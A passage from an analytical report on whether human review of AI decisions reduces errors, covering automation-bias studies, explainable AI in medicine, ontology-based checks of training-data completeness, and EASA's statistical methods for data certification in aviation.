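The general condition needs three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The share of wrong decisions after review is

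*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is smaller than *e* only if the corrections outnumber the new errors, so that *ce* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, review reduces the number of errors if

*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

In the example, the limit is 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.61%. Review adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer overturns more than 60 correct decisions, and this reviewer overturns 99. The table shows how the limit depends on the model's error rate.

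| Model's error rate | Highest *f* if the reviewer corrects 30% of errors | If she corrects 60% | If she corrects all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.61% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.10% |

A reviewer who was useful for a mediocre model can therefore do harm with a good one, even if her skill hasn't changed. If a model errs once in a thousand decisions, even a reviewer who catches every error reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns fewer than about one in a thousand of the correct decisions.

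Counting errors this way treats a missed tumour as no worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. If one miss is as bad as *W* false alarms, rereading the normal reports does more good than harm when *W* × *ce* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

The two invented models from the start of the report show how much this matters. Model A sends out 9,860 normal reports, 80 of them wrong. A radiologist with the same rates as before would find 48 of the 80 sick patients and wrongly flag about 98 healthy people, or two false alarms per patient found. Model B sends out 9,402 normal reports, two of them wrong. The same radiologist would find an average of 1.2 of the two sick patients and wrongly flag 94 healthy people, or 78 false alarms per patient found. Most hospitals would accept two false alarms per patient found. Some might accept 78 for a fatal disease, but they would be paying a radiologist to read 9,402 images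 and find about one patient.

The hospital can lower *f* by asking a second radiologist to confirm each overturned decision. But it cannot assume that *c* equals the share of tumours a radiologist finds when working alone, because the images the model gets wrong may also be the hardest for her, and she reads them after seeing the model's answer.

### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

In a randomized study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the advice they received came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. The clinicians were less accurate with the biased models than without any model. Adding heatmaps did not significantly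 reduce this loss of accuracy, even though they gave clinicians a chance to see that a model was relying on the wrong features.

Few studies report enough to calculate both *c* and *f*. One that does, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a much less serious task. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They judged one set of 20 cases without AI help. In the other sets they also saw GPT-4's verdict, either by itself, with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The researchers chose the cases so that four of the 20 verdicts in each set were wrong. The table gives averages per set, calculated from the paper's accuracy and over-reliance rates. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

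| What participants saw | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 4) | Right verdicts overturned (of 16) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Tutors, with reasons | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Tutors, with highlighting | 1.4 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Tutors, with both | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Panel, verdict only | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Panel, with reasons | 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Panel, with highlighting | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
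| Panel, with both | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Without any help, the tutors made 6.1 errors per set and the panel made 5.7. Seeing the model's verdicts made people somewhat more accurate, but every row in the table still has more errors than the four that would remain if nobody reviewed the model. The tutors who saw only the verdict corrected 34% of the wrong verdicts. By the formula, they would add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than 8.5% of the right verdicts, and they overturned 21%.

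The experiment also measured automation bias. Tutors working alone misjudged 52% of the cases that the model got wrong, so these cases were hard for people too. When they saw the model's wrong verdict, they misjudged 66%. For the panel, the share rose from 54% to 76%.

Across all conditions, the tutors, who were more experienced, accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts than the panel did. But they also rejected more of the right ones and were less accurate overall. An experienced reviewer who trusts her own judgement more will have a higher *c* and a higher *f*, and whether that is an improvement depends on how good the model is.

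These numbers don't carry over to radiology. The participants spent only about six to thirteen seconds on each case, their mistakes would harm nobody, and the model's 20% error rate was much higher than a hospital should accept for unreviewed decisions. A radiologist may also be far better than a tutor at recognising which verdicts are wrong. But a lower error rate would make the condition for useful review stricter.

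Experiments with doctors show that AI advice changes their decisions, often for the better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with it. Such results support giving doctors AI, but to support having doctors check the AI, they would also have to show that doctors using the AI do better than the AI alone.

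*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments, made this second comparison. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This average covers many kinds of task, few of them safety-critical, so it can't settle whether a particular hospital should keep its reviewers, but it is evidence against assuming that adding a competent human to a competent model is always safer.

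### Do explanations make people better reviewers?

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes her accept more of the model's correct decisions and fewer of its wrong ones. In the tutoring experiment, written reasons made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong decisions, and highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance. Neither type of explanation significantly affected accuracy. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the increase was not statistically significant.

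*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested 86 intensive care doctors, who prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases each. In some cases they saw what other doctors had prescribed. In others they saw an AI's suggestion, either alone or with a simple explanation listing the features that mattered most. The AI's suggestions significantly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors' own reports to find out whether explanations improve their reviews.

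Some results are more favourable. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, worked with eight professionals who look for brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They had the AI's help either from the start or as a check after marking the recording themselves. When the AI was used as a check, median performance at finding individual events was about 30% better with explanations than with the AI's results alone. The order may matter as much as the explanation, since someone who has already formed a judgement can compare it with the AI's instead of starting from it.

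This result warrants caution for three reasons. The study had only eight participants, and it measured their success against the same standard the developers had used to train the AI. The explained version also showed the AI's confidence and cut-off, not just the parts of the signal that had influenced it, so some of the benefit may come from the confidence scores. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence scores were much better than heatmaps at separating right answers from wrong ones.

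Kraft and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, which found that radiologists who saw which features of an X-ray had influenced the AI were more accurate than radiologists who saw the AI's prototype for the diagnosis. The first group was also more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without being aware of it. Greater receptiveness raises accuracy when the advice is good, but it is a drawback in a reviewer whose job is to catch bad advice.

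*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same problem. Explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct. The study can therefore show that explanations lower *f*, but not how they affect *c*, because there were no errors to catch.

Explanations can also take time. In the tutoring experiment, participants spent about six or seven seconds per case with the verdict alone and ten to thirteen with an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who estimated fetal age from scans were not significantly slower with explanations, but their average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

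Language models' fluent explanations may make the problem worse. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that when a model displays its steps in words like "I reconsider the evidence", people are more likely to treat it as an authority and defer to it. The displayed steps may not match how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues would discourage developers from having models give users reasons at all. They argue from psychology and philosophy rather than from an experiment, but their argument fits the finding that written reasons increased over-reliance while highlighting did not.

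There is little evidence on any of this, even though hospitals already use the technology. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies, among 13,860 search results, in which suitable users judged explanations from a real medical AI. It concludes that the value of explanation methods still has to be proven in practice. Kraft and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of evaluations of explainable AI, across all fields, involve real users doing their own work.

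### Real and nominal review

Review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A model given only one X-ray can't take into account that the patient lost ten kilos last month or that a shadow on the image was already there in 2019. A radiologist with the patient's records can, which lets her catch errors without overturning many correct decisions. If she has only the image and the model's answer, she can add only her skill at reading images, which a good model may already match.

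Likewise, according to PANELFIT's legal guidance, *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, anyone reviewing an automated decision under Article 22 needs the authority and capability to change it. They should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added. By this standard, review is nominal if the radiologist has ten seconds per image, needs her manager's permission to disagree, or sees only the model's conclusion.

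Nominal review can be worse than none. It costs money and catches few errors. It may also lead the hospital to drop other safeguards because a radiologist has signed every report, and she may take the blame for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching.

A hospital can't tell whether its radiologists' review is only nominal from how often they agree with the model. If the model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and one who signs everything agrees 100% of the time. Physicians have had high agreement with an automated prescription system in Utah, but a good model would get high agreement whether or not anyone reviewed it carefully.

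A better test is to mix in old cases with known answers, including some that the model got wrong, and count how many of the model's errors the radiologists correct and how many of its right answers they overturn. This measures *c* and *f* directly. To reduce automation bias, the hospital can have the radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often followed AI suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface forced them to stop and think. Such measures take more of the radiologists' time, which the hospital usually bought the model to save.

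The second premise is therefore true only under certain conditions. An explanation doesn't make review unnecessary, but that doesn't mean an expert should review every decision, because for some combinations of model and reviewer this would increase the number of errors. To find out whether reviewing every decision would reduce errors, a hospital needs to know the reviewer's *c* and *f*, and *e*, the model's error rate on the patients it will be used on. Reviewing decisions one at a time is a slow way to learn *e* when errors are rare, so the hospital also needs evidence about the model as a whole.

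## Can a domain ontology show that training data are complete?

Vonderhaar and colleagues look to the training data for evidence about the model as a whole. Their argument works only if developers can show that the data are complete by checking them against an independent list of what the domain contains.

### How the method works

The list takes the form of an ontology. A taxonomy is simpler and only sorts things into kinds. For example, a fire engine is a fire truck, and a fire truck is a fire vehicle. An ontology also includes other relations, such as that a fire engine has a ladder. Each statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "fire engine – has part – ladder". Software can combine triples to infer that a fire engine is a fire vehicle, even if nobody entered that fact. A knowledge graph uses the same kind of triple to describe individual things, such as a particular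 red fire engine built in 2009.

Vonderhaar and colleagues apply this to images of emergency road vehicles:

1. They list the kinds of vehicle. Most of the main categories come from KBpedia, a public knowledge base that combines Wikipedia, Wikidata and five other sources. KBpedia has an entry for ambulances but not for finer kinds, such as rapid organ recovery ambulances, so they add these from Wikipedia. The list has six main categories: medical, fire, police, rescue and mobile communications vehicles, and tow trucks.
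2. They list the ways in which image quality can vary. KBpedia doesn't cover this, so they rely on academic papers. The list contains four types of blur (including haze, which stands for fog), contrast, illumination, resolution and occlusion, which means that something hides part of the vehicle. Each has levels with numerical limits. Low occlusion, for example, means that 1% to 40% of the vehicle is hidden.
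3. They label each image by hand with the vehicles it shows and its level for each quality characteristic.
4. Software turns the labels into triples, such as "image 212 – has part – tow truck", and they load these into a graph database.
5. They count the images with each label by querying the database.
6. They compare the counts with the lists and flag whatever is missing.

The query for tow trucks counts everything that has a tow truck as a part. For the full dataset, the count is 84. If it were zero, the developers would know that they had to collect images of tow trucks.

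### The experiment with tow trucks and fog

Vonderhaar and colleagues used Google Images to build three datasets, each meant to have 504 images. The first contained everything on their lists, the second had no tow trucks, and the third had no fog. Few of the photographs they found were foggy, so they added most of the fog with software.

Vonderhaar and colleagues then trained a YOLOv8 detector on each dataset. YOLOv8 draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. All three detectors started from a model already trained on other images. To see the effect of the gaps, they tested the detectors on a special set of images. The set included 15 images showing a total of 16 tow trucks and 15 showing vehicles in fog. The table also gives each detector's overall precision, the share of its detections that were right, and its overall recall, the share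 of vehicles it found.

| Training data | Tow trucks identified | Foggy images right | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 of 16 | 10 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Without tow trucks | 0 of 16 | not compared | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Without fog | not compared | 6 of 15 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The queries had flagged both gaps, and Vonderhaar and colleagues consider both halves of the experiment successful.

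However, the tow-truck result was close to guaranteed. A detector can output only the classes in its training data, so one trained without the label "tow truck" can't output it, as Vonderhaar and colleagues' own argument implies. A harder test would leave out one kind of ambulance and keep the others. The detector could still output "medical vehicle", and the result would show whether a gap within a class matters.

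The score also counts only correct names. A car that mistakes a tow truck for a fire engine may still slow down and move over, but one that doesn't notice the truck may hit it.

The fog test is more informative, because a detector trained without fog can still recognise a police car in fog. But the test was very small. The full detector got 10 of the 15 images right, and the detector trained without fog got 6. Because both saw the same images, a paired test fits better, using only the images that one detector got right and the other got wrong. In the case most favourable to the method, there were four such images, and the full detector got all four right. If the foggy training images had made no difference, four disagreements would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still if the detectors disagreed about more images. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which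 assumes that the detectors saw different images, gives a probability of about 27% for a gap at least this large.

Each dataset also had only one training run. Training involves some randomness, so a second run on the same images could have given different scores.

The overall scores don't favour the full dataset either. The detector trained without fog had lower recall but much higher precision, and its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the detector trained on the full dataset. This comparison may not mean much, because each detector's overall scores probably come from images set aside from its own dataset. Vonderhaar and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small datasets and say that good overall performance was not their aim. Still, the detector trained on the full dataset, which had passed their completeness check, missed 41% of the vehicles and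 was wrong in 59% of its detections, which is too unreliable for use without review.

### What the check let through

The full dataset passed with only 20 foggy images, about 4% of the total, and its detector then failed on a third of the foggy test images. Vonderhaar and colleagues conclude that the process must also ensure there are enough images of each kind. Their definition of completeness already requires "enough instances", but they never say how many that is. The full dataset also passed with only one low-resolution image. The dataset without tow trucks had none, a second gap that their counts show but they don't discuss.

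Their queries also count only one label at a time. Vonderhaar and colleagues want each kind of vehicle to appear with each kind of quality problem, but the counts would be the same if all 20 foggy images showed police cars. Their quality levels allow 5,832 combinations, or 34,992 across the six categories of vehicle, and about 500 images can cover fewer than 2% of that larger total. Many of the combinations may not matter, but someone has to decide which ones do. In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) treats data as complete only if they cover all relevant combinations of conditions to the required degree.

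A query also can't find what the ontology itself leaves out. The quality ontology contains neither rain nor snow, so a dataset with no wet roads can pass. It also omits the camera's position. People take many of the photographs on Google Images from the pavement, whereas a car's camera records from the middle of the road. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), on datasets for urban driving, includes the sensor set-up in a dataset's description because it determines which parts of the surroundings the sensors can capture.

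Another problem is that the paper uses "completeness" for two different properties. A dataset is complete in the narrower sense if it contains every relevant kind of case, and representative if those kinds appear as often as they do in actual use. Vonderhaar and colleagues require both. But the real proportions of emergency vehicles differ from place to place, and finding them was outside the scope of their study, so they assumed that all six categories are equally common. The categories were not equally common in their dataset, because some photographs show several vehicles. Medical vehicles appeared in 103 images of the full dataset and tow trucks in 84, but the dataset still passed.

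The stated purpose of the method is to increase users' trust, but the experiment didn't involve any users. It therefore can't show whether seeing the counts would make an expert more willing to stop checking decisions, or whether she would be right to stop.

Vonderhaar and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, listing the unbalanced classes, the assumed proportions and the poor overall performance as threats to the validity of their results. They want to repeat the experiment with balanced classes, more images and longer training, and to add rain, snow and reflections. They describe the manual work as tedious and prone to mistakes, and hope to automate it. They also note that autonomous driving already runs without a human in the loop, and suggest trying the method in a field where experts still review decisions, such as cancer diagnosis.

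The study builds on its first author's master's thesis, *Defining Safe Training Datasets for Machine Learning Models Using Ontologies* (Vonder Haar, 2023). The group called for a larger experiment but does not appear to have published one.

### Pedestrians in wheelchairs

An earlier study, *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, comes closer to the harder test, in which a variant is missing from a class the detector knows. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) wanted a list of what pedestrians can look like. No expert document defines this, so they collected words that occur near "pedestrian" in books or that dictionaries relate to it. They searched 1.3 million tweets for triples containing these words, such as "bus – hit – wheelchair". The resulting network of 78 terms and 339 relations includes "wheelchair", and four of the five image datasets they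 examined had no wheelchair users.

A YOLOv5 detector missed about 13% of the wheelchair users in a test set of 106 images (recall 0.87). After it was retrained with 608 other images of people in wheelchairs, it missed about 6% (recall 0.94).

Unlike the detector without tow trucks, this one had the right label, "person", from the start. It also found 87% of the wheelchair users before the retraining, so a model can detect things that are missing from its training data. Halving the number of people it misses would still be a large gain in safety.

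Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers drew the boxes. In this version of the test, the correct box surrounds both the person and the wheelchair, and a detector's box counts as an error if it overlaps too little with the correct one. The retrained detector was trained on such boxes, while the original was trained on boxes around people only. When the researchers used separate boxes for the person and the chair, recall rose only from 0.935 to 0.957, assuming that two rows of their published results are swapped, as they appear to be.

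The study also didn't compare adding wheelchair images with adding other images. The same group made such a comparison in a follow-up, *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification* (Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues, 2022). They started with CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, and searched four other datasets for images with features that CityPersons lacked. They trained one detector on CityPersons alone, one on CityPersons plus the selected images, and one on CityPersons plus the same number of randomly chosen images. The table shows their mean average precision on new images, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding people without raising false alarms. The strict version also requires the boxes to fit closely.

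| Training data | Score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| With random images added | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| With selected images added | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The selected images raised the first score by 0.22 and the strict one by 0.12, but random images produced most of that gain (0.20 and 0.10). These numbers come from the paper's charts, whereas its text gives a gain of only about 0.01 for random images.

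Nearly half of the test images came from the same four datasets as the additions, so adding any images from those datasets would have made the training data more like the test data. A large improvement for a rare group such as wheelchair users can also have little effect on the average over all pedestrians. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selecting images from a list is useless, but it shows that an improvement after filling a gap is weak evidence for the list unless the researchers also try adding other images.

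### Changing the share of women in X-ray data

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the data's composition much more thoroughly in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points and tested each model on women and men separately. They kept the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data. To check whether the results held more generally, they also used a second X-ray collection and two other types of network.

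Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was still significantly worse than with balanced data. Models trained on equal numbers of women and men did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

A query that checks only whether the data contain X-rays of women would pass a dataset in which women make up a quarter of the patients. But a model trained on that dataset would do worse on women than it could have. A complete dataset can therefore still put a group at a disadvantage, and so can a representative one. If women are a quarter of the patients at a military hospital, data that match its patients exactly have the same 25/75 split. Developers may need to give a small group a larger share of the data than its share of the patients.

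Larrazabal and colleagues also found that most public datasets of this kind did not record each patient's sex. Even a perfect ontology wouldn't help with those datasets, because a query can't count labels that nobody entered.

### How the car industry uses ontologies

Carmakers and their suppliers use ontologies to organise data and plan tests. *Using a Knowledge Graph of Scenes to Enable Search of Autonomous Driving Data*, by Henson, Schmid and colleagues at Bosch, describes a knowledge graph that engineers can use to search the company's recordings. For example, an engineer who needs night scenes with cyclists can query the labels instead of watching the videos.

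Herrmann, Witt and colleagues build an ontology of what a car's perception system may encounter, including features that are particularly important for neural networks (*Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*). The researchers, from Bosch, Valeo, Stellantis and the data-labelling company Understand AI, use it to create a synthetic test dataset for a scenario like those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme.

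Ontologies can also help measure and fill gaps in training data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes using a knowledge graph to count the kinds of road situation in a route planner's training data. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2023) proposes generating synthetic training scenes of rare events from an ontology, since ordinary recordings seldom contain them.

Sharing such lists between companies is difficult because most large driving datasets use their own definitions. *Design and Implementation of an Ontology for Semantic Labeling and Testing* (2021) offers a public automotive ontology as a common vocabulary. Without a common vocabulary, pedestrian counts from two datasets may not be comparable, because only one may count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian.

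An ontology that lists 90% of the relevant situations is still very useful for searching recordings or finding gaps. But if a developer uses it to justify no longer reviewing decisions, people may get hurt in the situations it leaves out.

### Who checks the ontology?

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) defines training data as complete if they represent every concept that the ontology permits. It does not specify how detailed the ontology should be, although the result depends heavily on this. One photograph of an ambulance makes the data complete if the ontology contains only "emergency vehicle", whereas no dataset will ever be complete if it contains every model of ambulance in every kind of weather. Vonderhaar and colleagues' ontology includes rapid organ recovery ambulances, but they report counts only for the six main categories, so their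 full dataset could pass without containing any of these ambulances.

A more detailed list can still be wrong. For example, the automatic method in Barzamini and colleagues' follow-up produced the statement that a pedestrian "has a" motorist. They do not claim that their list is complete, and write that proving absolute completeness "seems impossible" because a system's surroundings change and nobody can foresee every kind of pedestrian.

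*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) gives the example of a person in a carnival costume whose unusual shape a perception system may not recognise. It proposes building up the list of relevant factors step by step by analysing dangerous traffic situations. If the number of such factors is finite and they leave recognisable traces in the data, conflicts that the list can't explain should become rarer as the list grows. Developers can test the ontology by checking whether this happens in practice, but the test depends on both assumptions. Evidence also keeps arriving while the system is in use, and according to the paper, developers have to keep maintaining the ontology during that time.

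A query can prove that a dataset is incomplete by finding no examples of a listed item. It can show that a dataset is complete only relative to a particular list, at a particular level of detail, and only if the labels are correct. A written list is still useful for Vonderhaar and colleagues' argument because experts can examine and criticise it before anyone trains a model, but showing that the data cover the list doesn't by itself justify trust in the model.

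A list of kinds also doesn't specify how many examples of each kind are needed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ontology-based checks do not capture the required statistics. It proposes adding probabilities to the ontology so that developers can compare the frequencies in their data with the expected ones. Rabe's doctoral thesis plan, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes checking separately whether the data cover every scenario, whether each scenario has a minimum number of examples, and whether the examples are distributed without bias. Vonderhaar and colleagues' full dataset met the first requirement for the labels they counted. To check the other two, they would have needed a minimum number of foggy images and an estimate of how often emergency vehicles drive in fog.

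## How do engineers measure whether data cover the conditions of use?

To put a trained model on an aircraft, a company has to justify the amount and proportion of data it has for each condition, in documents that an aviation authority can check. Producing this evidence is called data certification. The process starts from the conditions in which the model will work and ends with a dataset verified against those conditions.

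EASA calls its version of this process learning assurance. For conventional aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code and test the code against it. They can't do this with a trained model, because a learning algorithm sets its internal numbers. Learning assurance therefore also covers the data and the training.

### From operating conditions to a verified dataset

Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, added a second V for data and training, which turned the drawing into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. Developers prepare the data, plan the training, train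 the model, evaluate it on test data, transfer it to the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. They then return to the data and check independently that they used the data correctly throughout.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper gives each task in this process a code. For an imagined camera system that finds the runway during landing, the tasks that concern data are as follows:

1. Define the operational design domain (DA-03). The developers list the conditions in which the model has to work, such as weather, time of day and distance from the runway, with a range for each. They add properties of the sensor, such as blur from vibration. Experts review the list, the ranges and how the ranges depend on one another (DA-07).
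2. Write the data requirements (DA-04). These cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling, their protection against corruption, their completeness and representativeness, and how independent the training and test data must be.
3. Collect and label the data (DM-01 and DM-02). If the developers hire another company to label images, they have to set the quality it must reach.
4. Divide the data into three sets (DM-06): training data, validation data for choosing between versions of the model, and test data.
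5. Verify the data against the requirements, both along the way (DM-07) and at the end (DM-08).
6. Keep track of versions (CM-01). The developers must be able to trace each dataset back to its sources and reproduce every change they made to it.

DM-08 includes checking that the test data cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Neither DM-08 nor DA-04 gives a number for that level. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), regulators give no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet such objectives. Developers therefore have to propose a level and defend it.

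For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test data to share no data point with the training or validation data. But two consecutive frames from the same landing are separate data points that look almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model will seem better on new landings than it is. To prevent this, the developers would have to put all the frames from a landing in the same set.

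Test data can also become less useful when developers reuse them. Suppose the model misses runways at dusk during testing, and the developers add dusk images and retrain it. They have now used the test data to improve the model, so a second test on the same images may overstate its performance. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set after such a change. Cima and colleagues also say that developers must carefully control the evaluation of several models on one test set.

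The codes and wording above come from Issue 02. The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA). A model that learns in a simulator may have no fixed training dataset to inspect. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft therefore requires scenarios and knowledge bases, as well as data, to be correct, complete and representative.

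### Choosing what the data should look like

Issue 02 lists "anticipated means of compliance" for many objectives, which are ways of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. In the one for representativeness, DM-07-2, EASA asks developers to verify that they sampled the data independently and from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test.

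Coverage is harder to measure for whole images, since nobody can list every possible background. For these, EASA describes a program that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended conditions. The developers can test this program on some datasets that do and others that don't. The images need no labels, which reduces the work of testing, but someone still has to decide which images belong to the intended conditions.

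In August 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center showed how developers might carry out the checks for simple quantities. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* uses data from two experimental neural networks that tell an aircraft how to avoid another one. The vertical system advises it to climb or descend, and the horizontal system advises it to turn. Each of the 1.97 million rows of data records quantities at one moment in a simulated encounter, such as the distance between the aircraft. The researchers had run the simulations for other purposes and had not tried to make them representative, so the results illustrate the method but do not show whether the two systems are safe.

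To judge whether data are representative, one needs a target distribution, which states how often each value should occur. Stefani and colleagues propose looking for it in this order:

1. records from real operations;
2. representative simulations;
3. an assumption based on physics;
4. expert knowledge or existing standards.

If none of these is available, the developers flag the quantity as undefined. Whatever source they use, they record their reasons.

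The study based its target distributions on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, the time until the aircraft are closest falls steadily during an encounter, so recordings at a fixed rate should contain all values about equally often. The target for the aircraft's vertical speed was a bell curve, because aircraft spend most of their time near steady rates of climb or descent and rarely reach extreme ones.

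A poor result can come from a bad target as well as from bad data. The target for the difference in altitude spread widely over 2,800 feet in each direction, while most of the data lay within 500 feet. Stefani and colleagues write that realistic encounters do concentrate at small differences, so the poor score partly reflects their own assumption. They recommend replacing that assumption with records of actual flights. A developer could also cheat by choosing a target after looking at the data so that almost any dataset would pass, so an authority would want to know when the developer chose the target as well as why.

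### Why the chi-squared test fails on large datasets

The chi-squared test compares counts. The developers divide the range of a quantity into intervals, called bins, and work out how many data points the target distribution predicts for each. They then calculate

χ² = sum over all bins of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count.

If χ² exceeds a limit that depends on the number of bins, they conclude that the data don't follow the target.

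Suppose half of all landings should be from the east and half from the west, and the data contain 50.1% and 49.9%. With 1,000 landings, the counts are 501 and 499 instead of 500 each, and χ² is 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. The usual limit for two bins is 3.84, so the data pass. With ten million landings in the same proportions, each count is off by 10,000, so χ² is 20 + 20 = 40 and the data fail.

The mismatch is equally trivial in both cases. The test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference, and with ten million landings it almost certainly could not. For these proportions, any dataset with more than about 960,000 landings would fail. Developers need to know whether the difference is large enough to matter, which the test does not measure.

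Stefani and colleagues encountered this problem with the time until closest approach in the vertical system. Its values were almost perfectly evenly spread, as the target required, but failed the test for every number of bins the researchers tried. An earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft systems manufacturer, had found that the test can reject data that visually match the target.

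The test also assumes that the data points are independent. But successive rows from one simulated encounter describe the same two aircraft moments apart, so the 1.97 million rows contain much less information than 1.97 million independent rows would.

Small datasets have the opposite problem, because they can pass the test simply by having too few data to reveal a mismatch. Suppose the target is 50% clear weather, 30% rain and 20% fog, and a dataset of 20 images has 14 of clear weather, five of rain and one of fog. χ² is about 4.0, below the limit of 5.99 for three bins, so the dataset would pass with a quarter of the fog images it should have. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each bin, and fog has only four here.

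### Measuring the size of the mismatch

Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's V removes the effect of the sample size:

V = √(χ² ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of data points. In the example of the landings, V is 0.002 with both 1,000 landings and ten million.

The second measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p* is the share a bin should have and *q* is the share it does have, then

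D = sum over all bins of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*).

Take the same weather target as before, with a larger dataset that has 70% clear weather, 25% rain and 5% fog:

- Clear weather contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) = −0.168.
- Rain contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.25) = 0.055.
- Fog contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) = 0.277.

The total is about 0.16 rather than close to zero, mainly because the data contain too little fog. The divergence rises sharply when the data mostly lack a condition that the target contains, which makes it useful for finding gaps. If the data contained no fog at all, the formula would give infinity, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million instead of zero. The direction of the comparison also matters, since swapping *p* and *q* in this example lowers the result to 0.12.

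EASA prescribes no thresholds. Stefani and colleagues rate both measures on their own scales, whose thresholds they describe as guidance rather than regulatory limits. The scale for V adapts conventions that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed for the behavioural sciences.

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
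| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
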